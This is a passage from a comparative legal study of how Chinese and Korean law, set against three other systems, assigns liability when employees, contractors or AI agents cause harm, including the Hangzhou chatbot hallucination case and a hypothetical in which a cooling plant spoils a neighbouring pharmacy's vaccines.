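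Article 1192 covers cases where one private individual works for another, such as a cleaner whom a family hires directly. The family must pay if the cleaner's work injures a neighbour, and it has the same right of recourse as an employer. If the family books the cleaner through a cleaning company that employs her, the company is liable under article 1191 instead.

Under article 1193, a customer is not liable for harm that a contractor causes while doing the job, unless the customer was at fault in the order, the instructions or the choice of contractor. A shop owner who hires an unqualified person to repair a lift may be liable, and so may one who tells a competent repairer to skip the safety test. The article does not mention supervision. The omission makes sense because the contractor decides how to work.

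In 2024 the Supreme People's Court issued its first judicial interpretation of the Code's tort rules. It kept the employer's strict liability but extended Article 1191 to anyone who carries out an employer's work tasks, even without an employment relationship, and to people who work for registered sole traders. It also confirmed that convicting an employee of a crime committed in carrying out the work does not release the employer from paying the victim.

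The Court also explained how two defendants share liability. Suppose a contractor carelessly causes a loss of 100,000 yuan, and the judge finds the customer 30 per cent at fault for choosing an unqualified firm. The contractor owes the victim the whole 100,000. The customer is liable alongside the contractor for up to 30,000, but the victim cannot collect more than 100,000 in total. If each owed only its own share, the victim would lose 30,000 whenever the customer could not pay. The same scheme applies to dispatched workers. The client owes the whole sum, and the agency is liable alongside it to the extent of its own fault, such as sending someone unsuitable or neglecting training.

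### The Hangzhou chatbot case

In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court decided a lawsuit over an AI "hallucination", a false statement that a model presents as fact. Song and Wu (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, call it the first such lawsuit in China. A user named Liang had registered for a general-purpose chatbot app in March 2025 and accepted its user agreement. On 29 June Liang asked the chatbot about applying to a university, and the answer contained false information about one of the university's campuses.

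Liang objected, but the app's next answers repeated that the campus existed. The app also generated a proposal that the user receive 100,000 yuan if the information proved wrong. After Liang entered admissions information from the university's website, the app generated an acknowledgement of the error and a suggestion to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang did so, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that developed and ran the app.

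The judges first asked whether the promise of 100,000 yuan bound the company, a question of attribution. In Chinese law a promise is binding only if it is a *declaration of intent*, a statement by which a person means to create legal rights or duties. The judges held that because AI is not a legal person, it could not make such a declaration or act as the company's messenger, agent or representative. They also found that the company had not used the model as a tool to set or convey its own intention. Given ordinary expectations and business practice, they found that Liang could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise, and that nothing showed the company had otherwise agreed to be bound by the model's output.

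Only the point about legal personality applies to all software. A retailer that configures an AI agent to grant refunds up to 500 yuan uses it to convey the retailer's own intention, and customers have good reason to rely on its answers. A Chinese judge could hold the retailer to the refund without treating the software as a legal agent. The Air Canada case is closer to this example because the chatbot answered questions about the airline's own fares, whereas the chatbot Liang used promised money in a conversation about a university that its provider did not run.

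Liang also claimed in tort. The company would be strictly liable if the chatbot was a defective product, but the judges relied on China's administrative rules for generative AI to classify it as a service and applied the fault rule in article 1165. They reasoned that a general-purpose chatbot has no specific purpose against which to test its quality, that information is not usually highly dangerous, that the provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control each answer, and that strict liability might hold back the industry. The argument about control is the least convincing, because manufacturers cannot control every item they make either, and product liability exists partly for that reason.

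To decide whether the company was at fault, the judges distinguished three duties. A provider must strictly prevent output that the law prohibits. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and repeat the warning at the relevant moment when something important is at stake. It must also use the industry's usual techniques to make answers more reliable. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University whose comment accompanies Song and Wu's report, explains that the first duty is to achieve a result, so any prohibited output proves fault. For accuracy, a provider need only make a reasonable effort.

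The company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, which makes a model look up documents before answering. The judges found these measures sufficient. They added that providers must meet higher requirements in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026).

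The losses Liang claimed were purely financial, namely a missed chance to apply and the cost of checking the information and going to court. The judges therefore could not treat the harm as a sign that the company had acted unlawfully, as they might have done if the chatbot had damaged Liang's property. Liang also had no evidence of any loss, and the judges found that the false answer had not materially affected Liang's decision about where to apply. The claim would have failed even if the company had been careless, so the findings on care are a weaker guide to later cases. Neither side appealed.

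Other courts were free to disagree, because Chinese judgments are not binding precedents, and courts had already differed over copyright (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *China GenAI Litigation Update*). Two websites had produced images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. One court found infringement first and considered the provider's fault only when assessing damages. The other examined how far the provider had controlled or contributed to what its users did, and held it liable for failing to take reasonable care.

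### The Supreme People's Court's Opinions of September 2026

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published its *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law* (Fa Fa [2026] No. 10), which contain 24 articles and took effect the same day. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Opinions are a judicial policy document, which creates no new law and ranks below legislation and judicial interpretations. In practice lower courts will largely follow them, but judges must still base their decisions on a statute. The 2024 interpretation therefore has more formal authority than the Opinions.

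China has no general AI statute. The Supreme People's Court said in its announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), that it wanted judges to make full use of existing law, protect people from the abuse of AI and support innovation. It left open the questions on which it could not yet find agreement.

#### Article 3: fault and how to measure it

Article 3 directs judges to apply fault liability under article 1165 unless a statute clearly provides for presumed fault or strict liability. This makes it hard to extend employers' liability to software by analogy, as some German and American scholars propose, because article 1191 refers only to staff. As in England, however, an operator is still strictly liable if one of its employees was careless in configuring or monitoring an AI agent.

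Article 3 also lists what judges should consider when they decide whether a defendant was at fault. These factors include where the system is used, how autonomous it is, how transparent the technology and the information about it are, and what risks it creates and for how many people. For developers and providers, judges also consider what the defendant did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. For users, including firms that use an AI agent, judges consider how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

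The article does not specify whether each factor counts for or against liability. High autonomy may count against an operator, because software that acts without approval needs tighter limits, or in the operator's favour, because the operator had less control over the individual decision. Fang (方, 2026) criticises the Opinions on this point in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, a commentary first published in the newspaper *Guangming Daily*, writing that the standard for finding fault is still hard to apply. Fang also writes that developers, operators and users are each liable according to their fault and their technical control, and that "generated by AI" is no defence. On the latter point, Chinese law resembles California's ban on the autonomy defence.

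Using AI for something dangerous does not by itself remove the requirement of fault. Sun Haoliang, a law professor in Xi'an, writes in the *Legal Daily* (法治日报) article *规则转译* (2026) that medical and financial uses raise the provider's duty of care but leave fault liability in place. A hospital's AI provider must therefore take more care than a travel chatbot's provider, but an injured patient still has to prove that the provider took too little.

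#### Article 7: liability after a warning

Article 7 concerns generated content that harms someone's reputation, privacy or similar personal rights. A provider is liable if the victim notifies it and it does not promptly take measures such as stopping the model from generating the content. The notice must include initial evidence and the victim's real identity. A user who deliberately prompts a model to produce such content is liable, and the provider can be liable too if it does not act on a notice.

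The rule adapts article 1195 of the Civil Code, which protects internet platforms that remove unlawful posts when someone complains. Sun explains that a victim cannot supply a web address for text that a model generates anew each time, so a notice is valid without one, and the provider may have to block certain prompts instead of deleting a page. The comparison with platforms is also weaker because the model generates the text, and the Munich judges treated Google's AI summaries as Google's own statements for much the same reason.

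A Chinese AI provider may be liable even before it receives a notice. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (*People's Court Daily*, 人民法院报, 2026) describes the discussion of the draft in the Supreme People's Court's judicial committee. Committee members insisted that companies could not take the profits without the responsibility. They would not rule out applying article 1197 of the Code, which makes a platform jointly liable with a user if it knew or should have known of the user's wrong and did nothing.

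#### AI products and automated driving

Defective AI products remain subject to strict product liability. Sun's main example is the self-driving car, a physical product that can injure people directly, unlike generative AI, which mainly produces information. Judges decide whether an AI product is defective by considering its nature and purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how much control the user has over it.

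Even under strict product liability, the victim must first prove a defect, and a clear warning can affect whether a court finds one. Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, compare two earlier rulings on automatic emergency brakes. In Huaihua, a court found a car defective because its brakes worked much less well than advertised, although the manual stated that they could not replace the driver. In Taizhou, a court found no defect because the manual clearly informed buyers of the brakes' technical limits.

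The Opinions refer judges to the existing traffic and product liability rules for accidents involving automated driving. Most current cases involve driver assistance, in which a person remains in charge. If a car defect and a driver's mistake together cause an accident, the victim can sue the driver together with the producer or seller. Shen Weixing, a Tsinghua law professor, told China's state broadcaster (央视新闻) in *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that under article 1172 of the Code each defendant pays according to its share of responsibility, or an equal part if nobody can determine the shares.

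The driver's share will often be large. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reported that the Court published guiding cases on criminal liability in traffic in February 2026, under which drivers remain fully responsible for safety after switching on assisted driving. A proposed revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which legislators first considered in August, would treat self-driving cars differently. According to Liu (刘, 2026), in *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台*, the authorities would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed in self-driving mode. This rule would not cover compensation, but it follows the same idea as Wagner's proposal in Germany, that responsibility should move to manufacturers as drivers give up control.

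### Does Chinese law address AI agents?

The Court's summary of the 24 articles includes no rule specifically for AI agents that act on a user's behalf. Article 3 applies to them as it does to all AI, and its references to autonomy and to the user's foresight and control suit them well. But the Opinions do not settle when an AI agent's order binds its user, and the reasoning in the Hangzhou case is the best available guide to that question.

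Regulators have gone further than judges in addressing AI agents. According to the law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所), in its *人工智能月刊* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued implementation opinions on the proper use and innovative development of AI agents in spring 2026. The same newsletter lists a public hearing before Hangzhou's intermediate court about "traffic hijacking" by an AI agent. That dispute is between businesses, so it will not settle what an operator owes a stranger whose property its AI agent damages.

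### Room for innovation or room to escape

The Court chose fault liability partly to protect a young industry. According to Zhao, the Court explained that excessive liability at an early stage could discourage innovation. Shen expects the rule to spare developers from having to pay every time something goes wrong. Earlier in 2026, in an annual report to the legislature, the Court had praised judges for respecting the "margin for error" in new technology (Dang, 2026, *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*).

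The argument is strongest for developers of general-purpose models, who cannot know what millions of users will ask. It is weaker for firms that use AI in place of staff. A property company that buys an AI agent to run its cooling plant takes little technological risk and knows what the software is supposed to do. Strict liability would make the company include the cost of accidents when comparing the software with a technician. Under fault liability, strangers bear part of that cost, so the software looks cheaper than it is.

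The main objection to the rule is that victims must prove carelessness inside a system they cannot see, while providers hold the parameters, training records and logs. The Opinions address this with procedural rules. A judge can collect or secure evidence that a party cannot obtain, and may call on technical investigators and other experts. If a party that controls electronic data refuses without good reason to produce it, the judge may presume that the other side's claim about the data is true. In traffic cases the judge can also require manufacturers, sellers or operators to hand over complete driving records.

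These powers help a victim whose opponent hides a log, but not one whose opponent never kept a log or whose log shows what the software did but not why. A victim must also know enough about the system to ask for the right records. Ji Xuehong, a car industry expert whom Liu quotes, would make the better-informed party bear more of the burden of proof. That would bring Chinese law closer to presumed fault, but under article 1165 this would require a statute.

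### The test case under Chinese law

In version (a) the operator must pay for the vaccines under article 1191, because its employee carelessly chose the wrong setting while doing a work task. The weekly look at the records does not matter. If the technician was a dispatched worker, the operator is still liable as the firm that received and directed the worker. It could recover the money from its own technician only if the technician acted intentionally or with gross negligence, and a single wrong setting is unlikely to qualify as gross negligence.

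In version (b) the maintenance firm is a contractor, so article 1193 protects the operator unless it was at fault in its order, its instructions or its choice of firm. The operator chose an established firm and left the settings to the technician, so the pharmacy must sue the maintenance firm, which is strictly liable for its own technician. The operator would be liable if it had told the firm to raise the night temperature to save electricity.

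Version (c) falls under article 1165, and the pharmacy must prove that the operator was at fault. Each factor in article 3 supports arguments for both sides.

| Factor | Argument for the pharmacy | Argument for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and risk | One bad night could ruin goods behind a shared wall | Cooling an ordinary building is not dangerous |
| Autonomy | The AI agent changed settings without anyone's approval | Its permissions were limited |
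| Transparency | Every change was in a log that the operator could have read the next day | The operator kept the log and read it weekly |
| Foresight | Overheating is an obvious result of a wrong setting | Nobody could predict this particular change |
| Control | A nightly check would have caught the error, and an alarm or a narrower range might have prevented the damage | The operator cannot repair the model |

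The pharmacy has the better case if an alarm or a nightly check would have been cheap. The operator cannot rely much on the Hangzhou ruling, because a chatbot provider faces an unpredictable range of questions, while the operator had one plant to watch and knew which temperatures were safe. The warnings that protected the chatbot company would not help the operator either, because they tell users not to rely on an answer, and the pharmacy never relied on one. The pharmacy also lost its own goods, so it avoids the difficulty that Liang had with purely financial loss.

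A claim against the developer depends on whether the AI agent counts as a product. The Hangzhou judges' reasons for calling a chatbot a service apply less well here, because software that controls a cooling plant has a specific purpose, can be tested and acts directly on physical equipment. But a judge may call it a service if the developer only supplies it over the internet. If the AI agent was a defective product and the operator was also careless, a judge could divide the loss under article 1172, as in accidents involving driver assistance. With equal shares, the pharmacy would have to collect 100,000 euros from each of them, and it would lose half its compensation if the developer were insolvent.

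The pharmacy gains little from being a neighbour. Chinese law makes polluters strictly liable, but this probably does not cover heat that passes through a wall into a storeroom. Under a 2023 judicial interpretation, special liability for pollution does not cover harm that arises in an enclosed indoor space or reaches the victim without passing through air, water or soil in the environment.

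## Korea: a due-care defence that courts rarely accept

Under article 756 of Korea's Civil Act, which took effect in 1960, anyone who uses another person to carry out an undertaking must pay for damage that this helper does to a third person in the course of the work. The employer is not liable if it proves that it took due care in choosing the helper and supervising the work, or that the damage would have happened even with due care. The wording resembles section 831 of the German Civil Code. But Korean courts almost never accept the defence, so a stranger hurt by a careless employee is nearly as sure of compensation in Korea as in England.

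Kim Hyoung Seok (2012) concludes that the legislature intended to presume employers' fault but give them a defence that worked in practice. His study of how different countries design employers' liability, *사용자책임의 입법주의 연구*, examines the records of the committee that reviewed the draft code in the 1950s. One draft article would have let judges order even a blameless employer to pay, depending on the parties' means. The committee deleted it for fear that it would discourage individual enterprise, and suggested special statutes and accident insurance for places such as factories and mines.

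### Presumed fault that works like strict liability

Judges then set the standard of care so high that employers could rarely meet it, and Kim found hardly any judgment in which the defence had succeeded. Judges can still claim to apply the statute, because article 756 does not specify how much care an employer must take.

In return, the courts require that the helper was at fault, a condition that section 831 lacks. In a 1991 case, someone boarded a train on a platform ticket to see off a passenger and died jumping out after it had started. The Supreme Court thought the crew could not be expected to search every carriage for such visitors before departure, and that an announcement was enough. The crew had done nothing wrong, so their employer was not liable. In such cases the victim can still sue the employer under article 750, the general rule of fault liability, but must prove that the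 employer organised its business badly or carelessly used someone unfit for the task.

Kim approves of the result and would like the legislature to write it into the code, because a firm that profits from using helpers should also bear the cost of their accidents. Article 35 already makes companies liable for their directors' wrongs with no defence of due care, and Kim sees no good reason to treat a driver's wrongs differently. Some writers would keep the defence for households and small firms. Kim answers that a statute could not sensibly define a small firm by staff or turnover, which change from year to year, and that victims should not have to subsidise small business.

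### How courts decide what belongs to the job

Article 756 covers only damage that a helper does in relation to the work, and courts judge that relation by outward appearance. The Supreme Court (대법원, 2021) decided a claim by the daughters of a dead taxi driver. Their father and a colleague shared a car in alternating twelve-hour shifts and often quarrelled about its upkeep. One day in 2013 the father had to replace the brake lining in his own driving time. He came in early the next night, demanded an apology and started a fight. The colleague kicked him, he fell on the concrete floor, and he died eleven days later.

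The court held that an act is job-related if it objectively looks like part of the employer's business or connected with it, whatever the helper's private reasons. Deliberate violence counts as job-related if it happens close to the business in time and place and either arises in the course of the helper's work or has a work-related motive. The quarrel was about the taxi, so the company was liable. The company had changed the drivers' rota two days before the fight, but the court did not accept this as due care, because the company had probably known about their disputes for some time and did not separate them when the fight broke out. The court limited the company's liability to 30 per cent of the loss because the victim had attacked first.

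Other courts have taken a similarly broad view. In a judgment translated by LegalEngine, a Korean legal database, a court applied the same test and held an employer liable after its hotel staff injured customers. The law firm Shin & Kim describes a trial court's decision to allow an article 756 claim against an airline whose team leader tried to rape a subordinate at a private residence while she was reporting to the team leader on a security incident at work. In England, the personal vendetta of Morrisons' auditor counted heavily against the employees who sued the supermarket. A Korean court would have given it little weight, because the company had given the auditor the payroll data as part of the job.

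A victim cannot rely on the appearance test if they knew that the act lay outside the helper's job, or were grossly negligent in not noticing. A customer who hands cash to a bank clerk in a car park for a secret high-interest account may therefore lose a claim against the bank.

### Helpers who are not employees

Article 756 does not require an employment contract. On 29 May 2026 the Supreme Court (대법원, 2026) decided a case about an after-school care centre that the city of Gyeongju had set up and hired a charity to run for five years. A care teacher employed by the charity sexually abused a child during a class. The court held both the charity and the city liable and rejected each one's due-care defence in a few lines.

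The city argued that it had not been in charge of the teacher. The court replied that any relationship, including a contract for services, is enough if the principal has real power to direct and supervise. The test is whether the principal ought to supervise, because a test based on actual supervision would let principals avoid liability by not supervising. The contract let the city inspect the centre and its papers, approve changes to plans and budgets, and correct improper conduct itself. A statute also made the centre the city's own task. By extending its activities through the charity, the city took on a matching duty to supervise.

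Under article 757, by contrast, a customer is not liable for damage that an independent contractor does in carrying out the job, unless the customer was grossly negligent in the order or the instructions. The Supreme Court has long refused this protection to customers who keep detailed control over how the work proceeds. In a judgment that reversed a 1983 ruling of the Seoul High Court, it applied article 756 to such customers and extended the rule to subcontracts, and it repeated the rule in 1987 (대법원, 1987). Telling the workers how to do each step counts as detailed control, but checking that a builder follows the plans does not. Firms that contract out their own public or regulated tasks now face the greater risk, because they may have a duty to supervise that they did not carry out.

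In a case about a golf caddie, it was the victim who had no employment contract. According to Asia Business Daily's *First Civil Ruling on Employers Without Obligation to Prevent Harassment Being Illegal*, the caddie worked from July 2019 at a course run by Konkuk University's foundation, suffered continuous harassment from a superior and died in September 2020. A district court awarded the family about 170 million won, and the Supreme Court dismissed the foundation's appeal on 17 May 2024.

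The courts did not accept that the caddie was a worker under the Labor Standards Act, which contains the ban on workplace harassment, but this did not defeat the family's tort claim. The court reasoned that a victim of someone who abuses a superior position at work "does not necessarily have to be an employee", as quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Apartment Residents' Association President's Power Abuse Also Recognized*. Labour law and tort law can therefore treat the same person's status differently. The case does not decide when a firm must pay for harm that a caddie does to someone else, but the Gyeongju test would probably cover a caddie whom the course directs in detail.

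### Who finally bears the loss

Under the second paragraph of article 756, a person who supervises the work in the employer's place is liable alongside the employer. In a 1992 judgment (also translated by LegalEngine), the Supreme Court accepted a claim against someone who had supervised a careless worker on a building site for the company. The person must actually have been in a position to supervise that work, and a title alone is not enough.

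The third paragraph gives the employer or supervisor recourse against the helper, but judges have limited this right on grounds of good faith. The Supreme Court (대법원, 2017) lists the factors they weigh: the nature, size and facilities of the business; the employee's duties, pay, working conditions and attitude to work; the cause and nature of the wrong; and what the employer did to prevent or spread the loss. An employer that saved money on safety or insurance can therefore expect to recover less.

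This protects employees but not their insurers. In the 2017 case, a worker parked a vehicle on a slope without setting the handbrake, and it rolled into a colleague. The employer's insurer paid about 66 million won and claimed 70 per cent of it from the vehicle's insurer, which argued that good faith limited the claim. The court rejected the argument because the employee would not be paying. Kim Sang-Myeong (2013), in *사용자책임의 성립과 책임제한에 관한 연구*, would go further and allow recourse only for intent or gross negligence, the rule that already applies when the Korean state claims against its officials. China has since adopted the same rule for employers.

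### What the AI Framework Act requires

Korea's general AI statute, the AI Framework Act, has applied since 22 January 2026. Its strictest ordinary duties concern *high-impact AI*, meaning systems that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as health care, energy supply, transport, hiring and lending. A firm that offers AI, or a product or service built on it, must check in advance whether the system is high-impact. If it is, Article 34 requires the firm to run a risk management plan, explain the system's results as far as that is technically possible, protect users, have people manage and supervise the system, and keep documents showing that it did so.

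The duties fall on firms that develop AI or offer it to others. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) shows that the Ministry of Science and ICT narrowed the law further when it wrote the detailed rules. The original statute was meant to protect "affected persons", such as a rejected job applicant. The rules shifted the emphasis to "users", including companies that use another firm's AI. Developers must therefore protect sophisticated business customers who may have more control over the system than the developers do. Park calls this a misalignment of accountability, and the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy has asked for amendments.

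The Act contains no general rule on compensation. In the Korean chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026*, the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee expects courts to use the Act's duties as a benchmark for deciding whether a firm took due care. Ko Yugang, a law professor at Seoul National University, made a similar prediction about the EU's AI Act at a 2025 congress in Seoul, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI-Related Damages Require Presumption of Causation*. If Korean courts do this, a victim could point to a missing supervisor instead of having to work out what a careful firm would have done. The ministry has promised a year's grace before it imposes sanctions, but judges in civil cases can still take a breach into account.

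The benchmark will help some victims more than others. A patient misdiagnosed by high-impact software can argue that the law required human supervision to prevent exactly this kind of harm. A stranger harmed by an ordinary AI agent can't make that argument, because the duties don't apply to ordinary AI. Even for high-impact AI, a defendant may object that the duty to protect users isn't meant to protect strangers. The documents that the Act requires can also help the defendant. A lawyer cited by Lee (이, 2026), in *AI 사고, 집단소송으로 번질 수도…CEO가 직접 챙겨야*, advises companies to fulfil their duties and keep evidence that they did, since an AI accident could lead to large damages suits.

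### Presumptions, products and pending bills

Korea already eases the burden of proof for defective products. Since 2018 the Product Liability Act has required courts to presume that a product was defective when the manufacturer supplied it, and that the defect caused the harm, if the victim proves three facts: the harm occurred during normal use, its cause was within the manufacturer's practical control, and such harm does not ordinarily happen without a defect. The manufacturer can still rebut the presumption by showing another cause. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the science and technology of the time, a defence that developers of unpredictable software would raise.

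Whether this applies to software depends on how the software is supplied. The Act defines a product as a manufactured or processed *movable* thing, even if it forms part of another thing. A robot with an AI model inside fits the definition, but a model that a customer reaches over the internet probably does not. Chambers therefore expects courts to judge AI services under negligence or contract law. Park Shin-uk (2025), in *최근 인공지능법제의 사법(私法)상 함의*, points out that the EU's new Product Liability Directive has changed the definition of a product, so lawyers can no longer simply compare it with the Korean statute.

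The scholars at the 2025 congress wanted to go beyond products. They saw proof as difficult because AI systems are opaque, learn without direct human commands and are connected to many other systems. Ko reported that people had usually been at fault so far, through poor design, biased data or too little supervision, but a victim has to find that fault and link it to the harm. The scholars proposed that the law should, under defined conditions, presume the business's negligence or the causal link, and that courts should be able to order the disclosure of technical information. The presumption of a causal link matters most where several systems interact, because a victim may be able to prove negligence without knowing which error caused the harm.

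As of May 2026, Chambers found no liability regime specific to AI in Korea. Ahn (안, 2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the Framework Act between 22 June and 3 August, and none of those described there would change who compensates a victim. The most relevant bill, which Kim Hyun and eleven other members proposed on 25 June, would require firms to set an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risk that it malfunctions when connected to outside systems. That requirement would give judges a useful standard of care if it covered the firm using the agent as well as the one selling it.

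In late November, the National Assembly was pressing ahead with bills on robots. ZDNet Korea's *로봇·피지컬 AI 입법 속도 내는데…안전·책임 기준 '제각각'* (2026) reported criticism that each ministry regulates in its own way and that liability for accidents remains unsettled. Three days later, the outlet reported calls for a separate statute to protect AI users. The lawmaker Lee Ju-hee promised effective safeguards against emotional dependence and the risks of AI agents.

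### Could article 756 cover an AI agent?

Because Korean courts rarely accept the due-care defence, an analogy with article 756 is more attractive to victims than an analogy with section 831 is in Germany. If a court applied article 756 to AI agents by analogy, an operator would be liable for its agent's mistakes almost as strictly as for an employee's. The obstacle is that article 756 requires the employee to have been at fault, and software cannot be at fault. Chambers notes that Korean law leaves responsibility with the people or organisations that deploy the software.

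Even for human helpers, Korean scholars disagree about whether an employer should be liable only if the helper would be too. Kim Hyoung Seok defends this condition, arguing that if the person who did the harm would not have to pay, the event is simply an accident, and the victim should not be better off because that person happened to have an employer. But Kim also reports an influential opposing view, that it is enough for the helper to have caused the damage. On that view an AI agent fits article 756 much better, though a court would still have to read the article's word for a person as covering software. The court would also need a standard for judging the software's conduct, as Lior's proposal does in the United States.

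Kim's main economic argument supports the analogy more than Kim's reading of the condition does. If a firm should not be able to avoid the cost of accidents by having someone else do its work, the same should hold when software does the work. A judge could reply that the legislature should decide this, particularly because the 1950s committee rejected liability without fault and left exceptions to special statutes.

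Two neighbouring articles would be easier to extend to AI agents, because neither requires fault from whoever directly causes the harm. Article 755 makes those with a legal duty to supervise people who cannot be at fault, such as small children, liable unless they prove proper supervision. Article 759 applies a similar rule to those who keep animals. Applying these articles by analogy would give the victim of an AI agent a presumption of fault, but courts would again have to decide how much supervision is enough, a question they have made almost irrelevant for employers.

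### The test case under Korean law

In version (a) the pharmacy wins. The technician carelessly chose the wrong setting as part of the job, and a Korean court is very unlikely to accept the operator's weekly look at the records as due care. As in Germany, the operator also can't argue that the damage was inevitable. If a building manager supervised the technician in the operator's place, the pharmacy can sue the manager too. The operator would probably recover little from the technician, because it hadn't arranged the nightly check that would have prevented the loss.

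In version (b), article 757 protects the operator because it chose an established firm and gave no dangerous instructions. Reading the records once a week does not amount to detailed control of the work. The pharmacy might cite the Gyeongju judgment if the maintenance contract gave the operator wide rights to intervene, but no statute makes cooling a private building a public task, and the pharmacy was not in the operator's care. The maintenance firm is liable under article 756 for its own technician. Article 391, the counterpart of section 278 of the German code, would help the pharmacy only if the operator already owed it an obligation.

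In version (c) the pharmacy has several possible claims.

| Basis | What the pharmacy must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 750, against the operator | A careful operator would have installed an alarm, checked nightly or narrowed the settings | The operator holds most of the evidence |
| Article 756 by analogy, against the operator | The AI agent chose a setting that no careful technician would have chosen | Courts require a helper who was at fault |
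| Article 758, against the plant's possessor or owner | The plant lacked the safety that people can expect of such equipment | A wrong setting may be a mistake in running the plant, not a defect in it |
| Product Liability Act, against the developer | The three facts that trigger the presumption | Software supplied online is probably not a product |

Article 750 is the safest basis for the pharmacy's claim, and the outcome again depends on whether the judge thinks a weekly check was enough. The Framework Act adds little, because cooling an ordinary commercial building is not one of the listed high-impact uses, and the operator, which bought the AI agent for its own purposes, is a user that the rules protect. A judge can order the operator to produce its logs and, if it refuses, may accept what the pharmacy says about their contents.

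Article 758 could help the pharmacy much more. It makes the possessor of a structure, which can include fixed plant, liable for damage from defective installation or maintenance. A possessor who proves due care is not liable, but the owner then is, and has no such defence. If the operator owns the building, it is in effect strictly liable once the pharmacy has proved a defect. Courts ask whether the safety measures matched the danger, so the pharmacy would argue that a plant able to overheat the neighbour's storeroom overnight needs an alarm or an automatic cut-off. This argument does not depend on who chose the setting, and it could also help in version (b).

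The pharmacy has one advantage over its English counterpart in a claim against the developer, because the Korean statute covers damage to a business's stock. But even if the AI agent came built into a controller and so counted as a product, the pharmacy would have to show that the cause of the damage lay within the developer's practical control. The developer would point out that the operator decided which settings the AI agent was allowed to change.

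## The five systems compared

The table shows who pays for the pharmacy's spoiled vaccines, and who must prove what, when the wrong night setting came from an employee, an outside maintenance firm or an AI agent.

| | (a) Employee | (b) Maintenance firm | (c) AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Operator, unless it proves due care | The firm, unless it proves due care; the operator only if the pharmacy proves it was careless | Operator, if the pharmacy proves it was careless; a rule for neighbours may reverse the burden |
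| England | Operator, if the pharmacy proves the employee was careless | The firm, on the same proof; the operator hardly ever | Operator, if the pharmacy proves it was careless |
| United States | Operator, if the pharmacy proves the employee was careless | The firm, on the same proof; the operator possibly, as possessor of the building | Operator, if the pharmacy proves it was careless; in California it cannot blame the AI agent's autonomy |
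| China | Operator, if the pharmacy proves the employee was careless | The firm, on the same proof; the operator only for fault in its order, instructions or choice of firm | Operator, if the pharmacy proves it was careless; the judge may presume facts if it withholds its logs |
| Korea | Operator, if the pharmacy proves the employee was careless; a due-care defence almost never succeeds | The firm, on the same proof; the operator only for gross negligence in its order or instructions | Operator, if the pharmacy proves it was careless; possibly without fault if it owns a defective plant |

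The table leaves out the German claim between neighbours that needs no fault, which might make the operator pay in all three versions.

### Employees: one result by different routes

If an employee made the mistake, the pharmacy will very probably recover damages from the operator in all five countries. German and Korean judges reached this result although their codes give the employer a defence of due care. Korean judges raised the standard of care until the defence hardly ever succeeded, while German judges mostly kept section 831 as it was and developed other claims alongside it.

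Precedent probably explains part of the difference. The Reichsgericht had accepted the German defence and made it easier for large firms to use, so later judges could make it ineffective only by abandoning an established line of rulings. Parliament then let the 1967 draft lapse and kept the section in 2002, which made it harder for the courts to justify rejecting the defence outright. Korean judges had no comparable history tying them to a generous reading of their article.

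The other part of the explanation is that Korean and German law require different things of the helper. Korean courts require that the helper was at fault. If they also refuse the defence, the employer pays for the helper's fault, which is ordinary vicarious liability. Section 831 requires only that the helper acted unlawfully. A German court that rejected every proof of due care would therefore make employers pay even when neither they nor their staff were at fault, which the other four countries do not do.

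The agreement covers ordinary carelessness and not much more, because the systems still differ over a driver's sudden illness or an employee's private grudge.

### Contractors: somebody else is liable

In version (b), the pharmacy usually loses its claim against the operator but has a good claim against the maintenance firm, which is liable for its own technician. It is sensible for the business that directed the work to pay as long as it has money or insurance, but a small maintenance firm may well be unable to pay 200,000 euros. All five systems accept this risk in ordinary cases. They differ in how badly the principal must have behaved before it shares the liability.

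The division no longer works if the maintenance firm has itself replaced its technician with an AI agent. The pharmacy would then have to prove that the firm was careless, and the operator would still be protected because it chose an established firm. Each rule is defensible, but together they leave the pharmacy worse off than in any of the three versions in the table.

### How far software weakens the victim's position

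In England, the United States and China, an operator that replaces its technician with an AI agent is no longer strictly liable, and the victim must prove that the operator was at fault. The change is almost as large in Korea. It is smallest in Germany, where principals are liable for their assistants, human or artificial, only if they were at fault themselves, as Mayrhofer (2025) explains in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*. The German victim of an AI agent loses only the presumption that the operator was at fault.

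Mondaq's *Will employers be liable for harassment by an AI tool* considers a British employer that replaces staff with an AI system, which then harasses a worker. The employer would probably not be liable under the Equality Act, because harassment under the Act requires conduct by a person.

In the test case, the change might make little difference to the pharmacy, because a judge may well find the missing nightly check careless. The pharmacy also loses nothing if a careful technician would have chosen the same setting, because outside Germany it would have had no claim against the employer then either. The victim is worse off when the software makes a mistake that no careful employee would have made, although the operator took reasonable care, or when the operator was careless but the victim cannot prove it. Both situations become less common as judges demand more care and ease the burden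 of proof.

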